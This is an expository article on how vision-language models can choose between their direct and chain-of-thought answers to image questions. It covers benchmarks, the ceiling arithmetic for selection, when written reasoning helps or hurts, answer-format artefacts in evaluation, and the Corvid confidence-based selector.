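# Letting a vision-language model choose between its direct answer and its chain-of-thought answer

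## Two answers to one question, and what a choice between them can gain

Visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the free-form version, in which people can ask anything about an image and the system replies in words. The paper was released with a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Many of the answers are only a few words long, so a program can grade them.

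Most systems that do this today are vision-language models, also called multimodal large language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Usually, an image encoder converts the picture into a series of numerical vectors. A language model then processes those vectors together with the question and generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Depending on the prompt, a vision-language model can give a direct answer, which is just a word, a number or an option letter, or write out intermediate steps before giving a chain-of-thought answer. The practice of prompting for these steps comes from text-only models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that a model did better at arithmetic and commonsense problems after they showed it a few worked examples. Now an instruction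 to think step by step is usually enough, without the examples.

A model's direct answer and its chain-of-thought answer to the same question about an image often differ. Under self-selection, the model uses its own assessment to choose which one to return.

### One question, answered both ways

In *A-OKVQA*, Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) discuss a photograph of an old man on a cart and a question about what he has trouble doing. The photograph doesn't show him failing at anything. A direct answer would be a single word, "walking" if the model connects the cart with trouble walking and perhaps "driving" if it doesn't. A chain-of-thought answer might note that the man is sitting on a cart and that people use this type of cart to avoid walking, then conclude that he has trouble walking.

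Here the written steps supply the missing link, but they can also lead the model away from the right answer. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper on how models keep track of where things are, reports a case in which Gemma-3-4b was asked about the position of a bird. The model correctly wrote that a giraffe was clearly above the bird, but then answered "above", even though the bird was below the giraffe.

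In the notation of *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model M receives images I, a question q and an instruction p. With a direct instruction p_d, it returns only an answer, a = M(I, p_d, q). With a chain-of-thought instruction p_c, it returns reasoning r and an answer, (r, a) = M(I, p_c, q). The images and the question stay the same, so any difference between the answers comes from the instruction and the text the model writes after it (or from chance, if the model samples its tokens at random).

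Whether an answer counts as direct or chain-of-thought depends on when the experimenter reads it. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) takes the direct answer to be the option letter to which the model gives the higher probability immediately after the question. For the chain-of-thought answer, Zhang lets the model write up to 512 tokens of reasoning and then reads the letter in the same way. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from an easily confused condition in which the prompt ends with "Let me think step by step" but the experimenter scores the answer letters at the next token. That score does not belong to a chain-of-thought answer, because the model has not yet written any reasoning.

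### The benchmarks

Six test sets recur in this literature.

- *OK-VQA* (2019) introduced questions that need outside knowledge, because the picture and the question do not contain enough to answer them.
- A-OKVQA, the successor by Schwenk and colleagues, has about 25,000 questions that call for common sense about the scene as well as facts.
- AI2D, from *A Diagram Is Worth A Dozen Images* (2016), tests the reading of grade-school science diagrams.
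- *MathVista* (2023) tests mathematical reasoning over charts, geometric figures and other images.
- MMMU is a set of 11,500 college-level problems in 30 subjects, which Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, put together to test expert knowledge and perception.
- MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions that need the image; in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), models that saw only the text scored close to random guessing.

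These sets are not independent. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) counts 345 MMStar questions taken from MathVista, 196 from AI2D and 100 from MMMU. Gains on all four are therefore somewhat weaker evidence for a method than gains on four independent sets would be.

The term "direct answer" can also be confusing, because Schwenk and colleagues use it for a setting in which the model replies in free text instead of picking from four options, whether or not it reasons first.

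### Selecting, revising, abstaining

A selector returns one of the two answers it already has. It cannot produce a third.

Revision can produce a correct answer when both original answers are wrong, but it can also introduce an error when both are right. Selection can do neither, because it only returns one of the two answers. In *When to Rethink* (2026), a judge takes the image, the question and a first answer, and outputs yes to keep the answer or no to make the model rethink and generate a new one. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier, text-only form of revision, in which the model drafts a response, plans questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers them and writes a corrected response.

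*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) studies selective prediction, in which a system abstains from answering when its confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold generally lowers the error rate on the questions answered, but leaves more questions unanswered. An abstaining system has to separate the questions it will get right from those it won't, whereas a selector compares two answers to the same question.

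"Self-verification" can mean several of these procedures, which makes papers hard to compare. *When to Rethink* uses the term for the accept-or-redo check when the model acts as its own judge. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) uses it for a model scoring or ranking many of its own candidate answers. Some papers use it for a model choosing between its direct and chain-of-thought answers.

### Four groups of questions

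The possible gain from choosing between the two modes depends on how often one is right when the other is wrong. Each question belongs to one of four groups, depending on which of its two answers are right. The table shows the counts for an invented set of 100 questions, alongside Zhang's counts for Molmo-7B-D, an open vision-language model, on 2,850 two-option questions about spatial relations.

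| | Invented example | Molmo-7B-D (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 50 | 1,702 (59.7%) |
| Only the direct answer right | 10 | 421 (14.8%) |
| Only the chain-of-thought answer right | 20 | 373 (13.1%) |
| Neither right | 20 | 354 (12.4%) |
| Accuracy, always direct | 60% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy, always chain-of-thought | 70% | 72.8% |
| Ceiling | 80% | 87.6% |

Where both answers are right, the selector scores whatever it does. Where neither is right, it fails whatever it does. Only the two middle groups, the split questions, respond to the choice. Write B for the share of questions with both answers right, S for the share of split questions, and q for the fraction of split questions on which the selector picks the right answer. Then

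selector's accuracy = B + q × S.

A perfect selector has q = 1, so the highest possible score is B + S, the share of questions that at least one of the two answers gets right. A selector that chose the wrong answer whenever it could would still score B.

In the invented example, B is 50 and S is 30. Always using chain-of-thought gets 20 of the 30 split questions right, for a score of 70, so a selector has to get more than 20 of them right to do better. With 21 it scores 71. With 18 it scores 68, which is worse than always using chain-of-thought, even though the selector is right on 60% of the split questions. Choosing by coin toss scores 65 on average, midway between the two modes.

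More generally, to improve on the better mode alone, the selector must choose correctly on a larger share of split questions than that mode already gets right. This threshold is never below one half, and it rises as the split becomes more uneven. For Molmo-7B-D it is 53% (421 of 794). For Phi-3.5-Vision, another open model in Zhang's set, only the direct answer is right on 600 questions and only the chain-of-thought answer on 338, so the threshold is 64%. A selection accuracy of 60% would therefore beat the better mode for Molmo-7B-D but fall short of it for Phi-3.5-Vision.

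The possible gain also depends on how many questions are split. Among the eight models in Zhang's count, the share ranges from 33% of all questions for Phi-3.5-Vision to 7% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model trained to reason. Perfect selection would add only 2.9 points to the Qwen model's better mode.

The two modes' overall accuracies don't determine any of this. If the direct mode scores 60% and chain-of-thought scores 70%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 70%, if chain-of-thought also gets right every question that the direct mode does, to 100%, if the two modes never fail on the same question. A mode that is less accurate overall can still be useful to a selector. In *The Dual Mechanisms*, chain-of-thought lowered Gemma-3-4b's accuracy from 52.7% to 46.4%, but it also corrected 35.6% of the answers that the model had got wrong without it. Those corrections cover about 17% of all questions,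 and adding them to the original 52.7% puts the ceiling near 70%.

The same arithmetic works for text. In *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a language model choose between a chain-of-thought solution and a solution written as a Python program. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Codex scored 64.4% with chain of thought and 71.5% with programs, and a perfect selector would have scored 81.5%. Both methods were therefore right on 54.4% of problems, and exactly one was right on 27.1%. The selector chose correctly on 74.8% of those split problems, which gives 54.4 + 0.748 × 27.1 = 74.7%, the score they report.

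Zhao and colleagues also prove that a selector can improve on the better method overall even if its average probability of choosing the better one for a given question is far below 50%. This is consistent with the threshold of one half, which applies to the split questions, because their probability averages over all questions, including those on which the methods do equally well and the choice makes no difference.

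The ceiling includes lucky guesses, so it can overstate what a selector could gain. If two modes answered every two-option question by independent coin tosses, each would score 50% and their ceiling would be 75%, but no selector could come close to that because nothing would distinguish the lucky answers from the unlucky ones. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in a ChatGPT experiment that paired chain-of-thought with a second chain-of-thought run at a different sampling setting. The ceiling was 7.5 points above the single method, but the selector was right on only 52.2% of split problems and the gain was zero.

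The four groups also simplify in two ways. First, when a question has only two options, any disagreement between the answers makes it a split question. With more options or free text, the answers can differ and both be wrong, so a selector will sometimes choose between two wrong answers, which cannot affect the result. Second, free-text answers can earn partial credit. Under the standard rule, as *Survey of Visual Question Answering* (2017) gives it, ten people answer each question, and a model's answer scores the number of people who gave it divided by three, up to a maximum of 1. The ceiling is then the average, over all questions, of the higher of the two answers' scores.

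### What a confidence score has to do

A selector needs some sign of which answer is right, usually a confidence score. Token-likelihood confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Self-reported confidence comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct, or how likely it is to be. Consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer.

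A confidence score can be good in its calibration or in its ranking quality. Calibration is how closely the score matches how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Ranking quality is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. A score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no ranking quality, because it treats right and wrong answers alike. A score of 0.95 for each right answer and 0.90 for each wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated, since the answers rated 0.90 are never right.

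In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measure ranking quality with the prediction rejection ratio. They discard answers one at a time, least confident first, and plot the error rate among those that remain. The ratio is the area between this curve and the curve for discarding at random, divided by the same area for a perfect ranking. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the constant score of 0.6 would get 0 and the score with the two levels would get 1.

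For a selector, the ranking matters more, and the score must rank the right answer above the wrong answer to the same question when one is direct and the other comes from chain-of-thought reasoning. A score can rank direct answers well among themselves, and chain-of-thought answers well among themselves, and still fail to rank a direct answer correctly against a chain-of-thought answer.

There are four main approaches to making the choice. The first is to score each answer using the model's own signals, mainly its token probabilities, and keep the one with the higher score. *Corvid* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this when the two answers disagree. The second is to ask the model which answer is better, on the grounds that it can read both answers and the reasoning before it judges. The third is to give little weight to the model's assessment of itself, and instead either count how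 often repeated samples agree or use an outside judge. The fourth, mode routing, is to decide before answering whether the question calls for reasoning, which avoids generating two answers when one is enough.

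## When written reasoning helps and when it harms answers about images

All four approaches assume that neither mode is always better. If chain-of-thought answers were right whenever direct answers were, a system could reason every time instead of choosing.

Doubts about reasoning over images go back to the first open vision-language models. Awal, Zhang and Agrawal (2023), in *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, tried two standard step-by-step prompts on two of these models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. Accuracy fell on all four question sets they used. On A-OKVQA, the largest BLIP-2 model dropped from 54.7% to 47.4% and LLaVA from 52.7% to 45.6%. Reasoning still lowers accuracy on some kinds of question in today's much better models, so the weakness of the early models may not fully explain these drops.

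### Accuracy by type of task

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They gave 14 general-purpose models the same questions with a direct instruction and again with a chain-of-thought instruction. Six of the twelve tasks mainly test perception, and the other six mainly test reasoning. They also tested eight models trained to reason.

Among the perception tasks, chain-of-thought lowered performance by an average of 4.6% on visual grounding (giving the coordinates of the object that a phrase describes), 3.3% on knowledge-based questions and 4.8% on counting. Among the reasoning tasks, it raised performance by 6.1% on mathematics, 2.9% on science and 4.9% on questions about several images. On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, it tended to help larger models and harm smaller ones.

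Two examples show why it matters whether a model uses its direct answer or its chain-of-thought answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to find x in a figure where the angles x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 make up a straight line. Its direct answer was 168. When it wrote out the steps, it added the fractions to get 15x/12 = 180 and reached the correct answer, 144. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to count the items in a picture of nine. It listed a purple bicycle, a yellow car, a blue scooter and four more cars, then answered seven. Writing helps with the algebra because each line makes the next one easier. A written count is wrong if the model misses any objects when it reads the picture, and here it missed two.

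Most of the twelve tasks had only 200 questions, so a 4.8% drop in counting amounts to about ten questions per model. The models also date mostly from 2024 and 2025. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their exact size, and earlier work supports that direction. Three years before, Awal and colleagues had found a loss with quite different models on A-OKVQA, the source of the knowledge-based questions.

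*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on three test sets that depend heavily on the image. ChartQA has questions about charts, CLEVR about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and CV-Bench about fine visual detail in varied pictures.

| Model | Test set | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Change in points |
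|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ChartQA | 83.4% | 79.2% | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CLEVR | 86.3% | 85.7% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CV-Bench | 70.8% | 67.0% | −3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | ChartQA | 86.3% | 82.3% | −3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | CLEVR | 65.5% | 65.2% | −0.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | CV-Bench | 61.8% | 59.8% | −2.0 |

Direct answers score higher in all six comparisons. The CLEVR differences are about half a point or less and could easily be noise, but the ChartQA differences are around four points. The ChartQA result is a little surprising, because many chart questions involve arithmetic, where reasoning should help. But the model must first read the values off the chart, and if it misreads them, its answer will be wrong even if it adds them correctly.

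Results on video questions are more mixed. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,680 questions about space and movement in videos, mostly filmed from the viewpoint of someone moving through a place. It compares thinking and non-thinking versions of nine models. The table shows how many points accuracy changes when the model reasons first.

| Model | What is in view now | What was in view earlier | Imagined changes and routes | Map of the whole place | Overall |
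|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +1.7 | −1.1 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | −1.3 | +6.0 | −1.8 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | −7.7 | +1.7 | +3.2 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −1.8 | +0.1 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.8 | +3.5 | +2.3 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −4.9 | +4.3 | −6.1 | +1.5 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.1 | +9.4 | +4.3 | +10.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.5 | +6.3 | +1.5 | +10.0 | +4.3 |
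| Grok-4.1-Fast | +3.2 | +5.2 | −0.3 | +4.5 | +3.2 |

Reasoning helped eight of the nine models with things that had left the view, by 3.9 points on average over all nine. These questions require the model to connect moments from different parts of the video. For what is in view at the time of the question, six of the nine did worse with reasoning, and the average change was −1.0. That fits the split between perception and reasoning that Jin and colleagues found in still images. But the variation between models is at least as large as the variation between tasks. Qwen3.5-9B gained on every kind of question, while its 4B sibling lost 6.1 points on imagined changes and routes. (Qwen3-VL comes in separately trained Instruct and Thinking versions, so its rows may also reflect the difference in training.)

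A rule such as "reason about mathematics, answer directly when counting" would therefore be right on average for many models but wrong for some. It would also ignore variation within a task, since reasoning can correct many answers even when there is an average drop of 4.8%.

### Losing sight of the image

One explanation for the losses is that a model relies less on the image as its reasoning gets longer. Jin and colleagues divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label the places where a model reconsidered what it saw ("Let me double-check the image") or reconsidered its argument ("my earlier assumption might be wrong"). Reconsiderations of the image declined steadily from the start, while those of the argument became more common until around the middle and then declined.

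They found the same trend in the models' attention weights, which determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model trained to reason, attention shifted from the image toward the reasoning text as the text grew. When Jin and colleagues covered the crucial part of an image with a mosaic, models expressed more doubt but seldom declined to answer.

However, a model that attends less to the image may still have the information it needs, because it might already have copied the relevant facts into its text. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, mainly on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. While the model wrote its answer, they blocked the new tokens from attending to the image but kept everything the model had computed from it earlier.

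Blocking the model's access to the image while it generated a response did not make direct answers less accurate. The model had apparently extracted the necessary information from the image while processing the question. Chain-of-thought answers became less accurate, both on generated scenes with six or seven objects and on photographs from TallyQA, a set of counting questions. On the generated scenes, the loss was large when the block began with the first token and small when it began after 64 tokens. Accuracy did not fall in a control condition that kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer immediately, so the instruction alone does not explain the effect.

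A follow-up task, in which the model counted the objects of one colour in one quarter of a scene, helps to explain the timing. Blocking the image before the model had written down the colours lowered its accuracy, but blocking it after the model had written enough of them to settle the count had no measurable effect. Osaka and colleagues also replaced the model's stored image data with data from a recoloured scene that had a different count. This moved answers toward the new count only when they did it before the model had written down the colours.

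So fading attention to the image can be harmless when the written notes are complete and correct. The same result suggests that a mistake in the notes is hard to undo, because by then the answer depends much less on the image. A direct answer also seems to get its visual information from what the model took in while reading the question, whereas a chain-of-thought answer gets it from what the model then writes down. This would explain how one can be right when the other is wrong.

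### Mistakes that enter the written steps

A chain of thought can go wrong because the model writes something false about the image and then reasons correctly from it. Awal and colleagues noticed that LLaVA wrote long explanations and often hallucinated details that weren't in the image. They tried cutting each explanation to one sentence before asking for the answer, because they thought longer explanations gave the model more chances to hallucinate. With the largest BLIP-2 model on A-OKVQA, this lowered accuracy further, from 47.4% to 44.9%, so length alone was evidently not the problem, at least for that model.

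Li and colleagues examined the wrong answers that models gave to their video questions in thinking mode. They gave GPT-5.4 each reasoning trace and frames from the part of the video that held the evidence, then took the majority of three verdicts. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5, between 60% and 80% of these traces either claimed a spatial relation that the frames did not show or relied on general knowledge without citing anything visible.

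These figures describe only the failures and don't establish that written reasoning caused them, because a model that misperceives a room while reasoning may also misperceive it when answering directly. Showing that reasoning caused the error requires cases in which the direct answer was right. Jin and colleagues give one, a puzzle about the missing number in a hexagon. GPT-4o correctly answered 3 when told to reply at once. When it reasoned first, it tried sums of opposite numbers, sums of three in a row, and averages, said the missing number was 6, and then answered 8 after unspecified "additional checks".

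Models generally have more trouble with the visual part of reasoning. Jin and colleagues split problems into sub-questions that needed the image and sub-questions that needed only text, such as solving an equation once the numbers are known. Models scored about 20% lower on the visual sub-questions, and those scores correlated more closely with performance on the full problems than the text-only scores did. Chain-of-thought mostly adds text, so it helps most with the part that models already do well.

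### Early commitment

The third explanation, almost the opposite of the second, is that the written steps neither help nor harm the answer, because the model has already chosen it and the reasoning just leads back to it.

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tracked how 18 models' answers changed during reasoning. They cut off each model's written reasoning after each step and measured the probabilities of the answer letters at that point. When the final answer was wrong, the wrong letter usually led early, and its probability stayed high or rose. Later steps mostly reinforced whichever answer was leading.

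They also recorded the step at which a model settled on its final answer, counting the answer before any reasoning as step 0. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was right, the median was step 0, so in at least half of those cases the reasoning did not change the answer. For its reasoning-trained counterpart, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the median was step 6 when it was right and step 1 when it was wrong. This model tends to settle sooner when it is wrong, the opposite of what one might expect if a quick decision meant an easy question.

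In one example, two lines cross. Angle 1 is 50°, and angle 2 is directly opposite, so it is also 50°. Qwen2.5-VL-32B first answered 130°. It then wrote that the two angles add up to 180°, which is true of neighbouring angles but not of opposite ones, and answered 130° again. Both answers were wrong, apparently for the same reason. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking made the same mistake in its reasoning, but its answer before reasoning was 50°, so a selector could have chosen the correct answer. This second model's answer had changed to 130° by the end of the first reasoning step, before it had written anything about angles, and it never rechecked the diagram.

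Sinha and colleagues measure commitment differently. They insert "Therefore the answer is" at successive points in the reasoning and record the probability the model gives the correct answer. They average this over the whole chain, relative to a neutral baseline token. Smaller models generally scored higher, which Sinha and colleagues read as a sign of premature commitment. But the measure tracks only the correct answer, so a high score can also mean that the question was easy for the model. A higher score doesn't always come with lower accuracy. On CLEVR, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a higher commitment score than InternVL3.5-4B (0.856 against 0.637) and was 15 points more accurate.

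Their training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned six models on worked examples with two extra penalties, one for making the answer probable too early in the reasoning and one for paying too little attention to the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR, ordinary fine-tuning gave 84.2% accuracy. The first penalty alone raised this to 84.7%, the second alone to 85.6%, and the two together to 86.5%. Both faults therefore seem to lower accuracy somewhat, and neglecting the image lowers it more.

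Correcting them did not make reasoning better on every benchmark. Sinha and colleagues compared the results with the same models fine-tuned to answer directly. On CLEVR, chain-of-thought scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher for five of the six models. On ChartQA, direct answers stayed ahead for all six, by 0.3 to 3.1 points.

### Why early commitment lowers the ceiling

Early commitment limits how much a selector can gain, because it makes the direct and chain-of-thought answers wrong on the same questions. Suppose the direct answer is right on 60% of questions, and reasoning from scratch would be right on 70%, independently of the direct answer. Both would then be wrong on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of questions, so a perfect selector would be right on 88%.

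Suppose that on a random half of the questions, the direct answer is already fixed before the model reasons, and the reasoning only repeats it. On that half, both answers are wrong 40% of the time. On the other half, both are wrong 12% of the time, as before. Both answers are therefore wrong on 26% of all questions, which lowers the ceiling on a selector's accuracy to 74%. Chain-of-thought accuracy also falls, to 65%, so the most a selector can gain over the better mode shrinks from 18 points to 9. If the answer were always fixed in advance, the two answers would always agree and a selector could not improve accuracy.

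Sánchez Villegas and colleagues give the counts needed to check this on real data. They used 436 questions from MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, in versions that move information from the text into the picture. The table shows accuracies and ceilings calculated from their counts for the version with the most text and the version in which the whole problem is in the image.

| | Instruct, most text | Instruct, image only | Thinking, most text | Thinking, image only |
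|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 242 | 106 | 122 | 92 |
| Only the direct answer right | 30 | 47 | 5 | 16 |
| Only the chain-of-thought answer right | 96 | 146 | 185 | 162 |
| Neither right | 68 | 137 | 124 | 166 |
| Accuracy, direct | 62.4% | 35.1% | 29.1% | 24.8% |
| Accuracy, chain-of-thought | 77.5% | 57.8% | 70.4% | 58.3% |
| Ceiling | 84.4% | 68.6% | 71.6% | 61.9% |
| Ceiling if errors were independent | 91.5% | 72.6% | 79.0% | 68.6% |

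*Instruct and Thinking are the two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B.*

In every column, the ceiling is 4 to 7.5 points lower than it would be if the two modes erred independently. Early commitment is one likely reason. Another is that some questions are hard, and an unfamiliar theorem or an unclear diagram will make both modes fail whether or not the model commits early. These counts cannot separate the two causes.

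The Instruct model often changes its initial answer after reasoning. In the version with the most text, it got 164 questions wrong before reasoning and corrected 96 of them. It also changed 30 right answers to wrong ones. A selector could recover at most those 30, which would add 6.9 points to the chain-of-thought score. The maximum gain is 47 answers, or 10.8 points, in the image-only version, and only 5 answers, or 1.1 points, for the Thinking model with the most text. Even if a selector for the Thinking model chose correctly on all five questions where only the direct answer is right, it would have to choose the chain-of-thought answer on more than 97% of the questions where only that answer is right to avoid scoring below chain-of-thought alone.

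### Gaps that come from the answer format

The Thinking model's direct accuracy in that table looks suspiciously low. It scores 29.1% and 24.8% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would give about 25%, while the Instruct model scores 62.4% and 35.1% on the same questions. Training the model to reason probably didn't remove most of its ability to answer without writing. More likely, a model trained to write before answering gives unreliable answer letters when the experimenter takes its answer before it has written anything. If so, part of the apparent benefit of reasoning comes from how the direct answer was obtained.

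An evaluation can also make chain-of-thought look too weak by scoring the answer letters before the model has written any reasoning. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision--Language Models* measures the effect of this error. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.8% with direct prompting, 45.5% with this error, and 75.2% when it was allowed to write its reasoning.

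Most of the apparent damage therefore came from the model's tendency to pick the first option, not from reasoning. When the experimenters shuffled the contents of the options, it still chose the first one 93.5% of the time. The model's internal state at that same point still contained information about the right answer, which a simple classifier trained on that state recovered 78.9% of the time. The procedure cut accuracy from 82.5% to 28.5% on the diagram questions of AI2D but raised it from 93.3% to 99.1% on MMBench, another multiple-choice set, so subtracting a fixed correction can't remove the artefact.

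Even the fairer comparison, 80.8% for direct prompting against 75.2% for chain-of-thought, needs care. The scoring program found no recognisable answer in 215 of the 4,241 chain-of-thought outputs and counted them all as wrong. Leaving them out raises chain-of-thought accuracy to about 79.3%. On the 2,017 questions with images, direct prompting scored 83.5% and chain-of-thought 80.6%, with 121 unreadable outputs. Leaving those out raises chain-of-thought accuracy to about 85.8%, above direct prompting's score on all 2,017 questions. Which mode scores higher on image questions therefore depends on how one treats the unreadable outputs. Leaving them out is not quite fair either, because the model may have failed to finish on the hardest questions.

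The prompt's wording also affects accuracy. Across eleven prompt endings, accuracy after generation ranged from 76.8% to 87.5%, a wider spread than any average difference between modes that Jin and colleagues report.

Free-text answers are also harder to score, because exact matching rejects a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Awal and colleagues found that LLaVA scored 0.4% on A-OKVQA under exact matching and 50.7% once a second language model had extracted the short answer from each reply. Chain-of-thought outputs are more exposed to this problem because they are longer. They can also run out of tokens. In Li and colleagues' video test, most of Qwen3.5's wrong traces reached the 32,000-token limit without giving an answer letter.

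Chain-of-thought outputs with no readable answer can make a selector seem better at judging answers than it is. If such an output counts as wrong and the direct answer is right, the question is counted as a split question, one where only one of the two answers is correct. A rule that returned the direct answer whenever the chain-of-thought output contained no answer would get all of these questions right without comparing any answers. Such outputs make up 5.1% of the total on the full ScienceQA set. If direct answers are as accurate on those questions as elsewhere, that rule alone would raise chain-of-thought accuracy by about four percentage points.

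## The case for scoring both answers from the model's own signals

Scoring answers by the model's own token probabilities takes almost no computation beyond generating the answers, and it needs no outside judge or graded training examples. It can work only if right answers tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones.

Direct answers, at least, tend to be more accurate when the model is more confident in them. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering*, sorted models' direct answers to text, image and video questions by the lowest probability the model gave to any token, then divided them into ten equal groups. The correlation between a group's confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.95. Grouping smooths out a lot of variation, so the correlation for single answers would be lower. This evidence isn't enough for a selector,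 which has to compare a direct answer with a chain-of-thought answer.

### How Corvid chooses

The best-developed case for comparing the two answers this way is Corvid, which Jiang and colleagues built on the language model Llama3-8B-Instruct. They first trained it on about a million examples. Roughly a fifth contained written reasoning, and nearly a third were reasoning questions with only a direct answer, so the resulting model, Corvid-base, was trained to answer both ways. They then trained it further on 320,000 examples, all with written reasoning, to produce Corvid-o1.

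Jiang and colleagues wanted to stop the model from reasoning at length about easy questions, where it may talk itself out of a right answer, and from answering hard ones too quickly. Corvid doesn't try to judge the difficulty in advance. It works as follows:

1. Generate a direct response and a chain-of-thought response to the same image and question.
2. Extract the answer from each. If the two answers match, return that answer.
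3. If they differ, give each response the score (1 − α)S + αC.
4. Return the answer from the response with the higher score, or the chain-of-thought answer if the scores are equal.

C is token-likelihood confidence. For a response of T tokens,

C = exp[(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_T) / T],

where P_t is the probability of token t given everything before it. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or 1 divided by the perplexity. Taking a mean matters because the plain product of a hundred probabilities is tiny even when each one is high, so a long response would almost always lose to a short one.

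S measures how well the response fits the picture. It is the cosine similarity between the language model's output representations of the image and the text, so it is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. In the first stage of training, Jiang and colleagues rewarded the model for giving matching images and captions a higher similarity than mismatched ones. That should help S detect text about the wrong picture. It may not help much with a wrong answer about the right picture, since "the bird is above the giraffe" and "the bird is below the giraffe" mention the same animals.

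The weight α is 0.7, so confidence counts for more than similarity. In the following invented example, the direct answer is option A and the chain-of-thought answer is option D. The chain-of-thought response is four tokens long to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Direct (A) | Chain-of-thought (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 |
| C | √0.36 = 0.60 | ⁴√0.324 = 0.75 |
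| S | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Score with α = 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.65 |
| Score with α = 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.53 | 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.51 |

Corvid returns D. With α at 0.3 it would have returned A, because the direct response has the higher similarity.

### Corvid's results

Jiang and colleagues used nine benchmarks to compare choosing between the two answers with always answering directly and with always reasoning. WeMath, MathVision and DynaMath are also sets of math problems with images.

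| Benchmark | Base, direct | Base, chain-of-thought | Base, selected | o1, direct | o1, chain-of-thought | o1, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 54.1 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 54.5 | 61.1 | 65.2 |
| MMMU | 45.9 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 47.6 | 55.7 | 59.7 |
| ScienceQA (with images) | 87.3 | 89.4 | 93.2 | 86.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| AI2D | 78.3 | 67.7 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| MathVista | 44.3 | 57.6 | 64.8 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 72.0 |
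| MathVerse | 22.8 | 32.5 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 36.5 | 40.1 |
| WeMath | 31.6 | 46.7 | 54.0 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| MathVision | 15.4 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 30.1 |
| DynaMath | 20.3 | 23.9 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 31.9 | 33.2 |
| Average | 44.4 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 59.9 |

Selection beats both modes in all 18 comparisons. On average, it scores 5.9 points higher than always reasoning for Corvid-base and 3.7 points higher for Corvid-o1.

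On AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, Corvid-base scored 10.6 points lower when it always reasoned than when it always answered directly, perhaps partly because its training data included about 4,000 AI2D examples with direct answers. Selecting between the two answers still scored 4.5 points above the direct mode. On MathVista, the direct mode scored 13.3 points below the reasoning mode, and selection again beat both. A selector that always chose the same mode would have scored far below the better mode on one of the two benchmarks, and could not have beaten the mode it chose on either.

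On MMStar, Corvid-o1 scores 61.1% with its chain-of-thought answers alone and 65.2% with selection. The gain moves it past Ovis2-8B, the best rival of similar size, which scores 64.6%. Selection also moves Corvid-o1 past Ovis2-8B on MMMU, where Ovis2-8B scores 57.4%.

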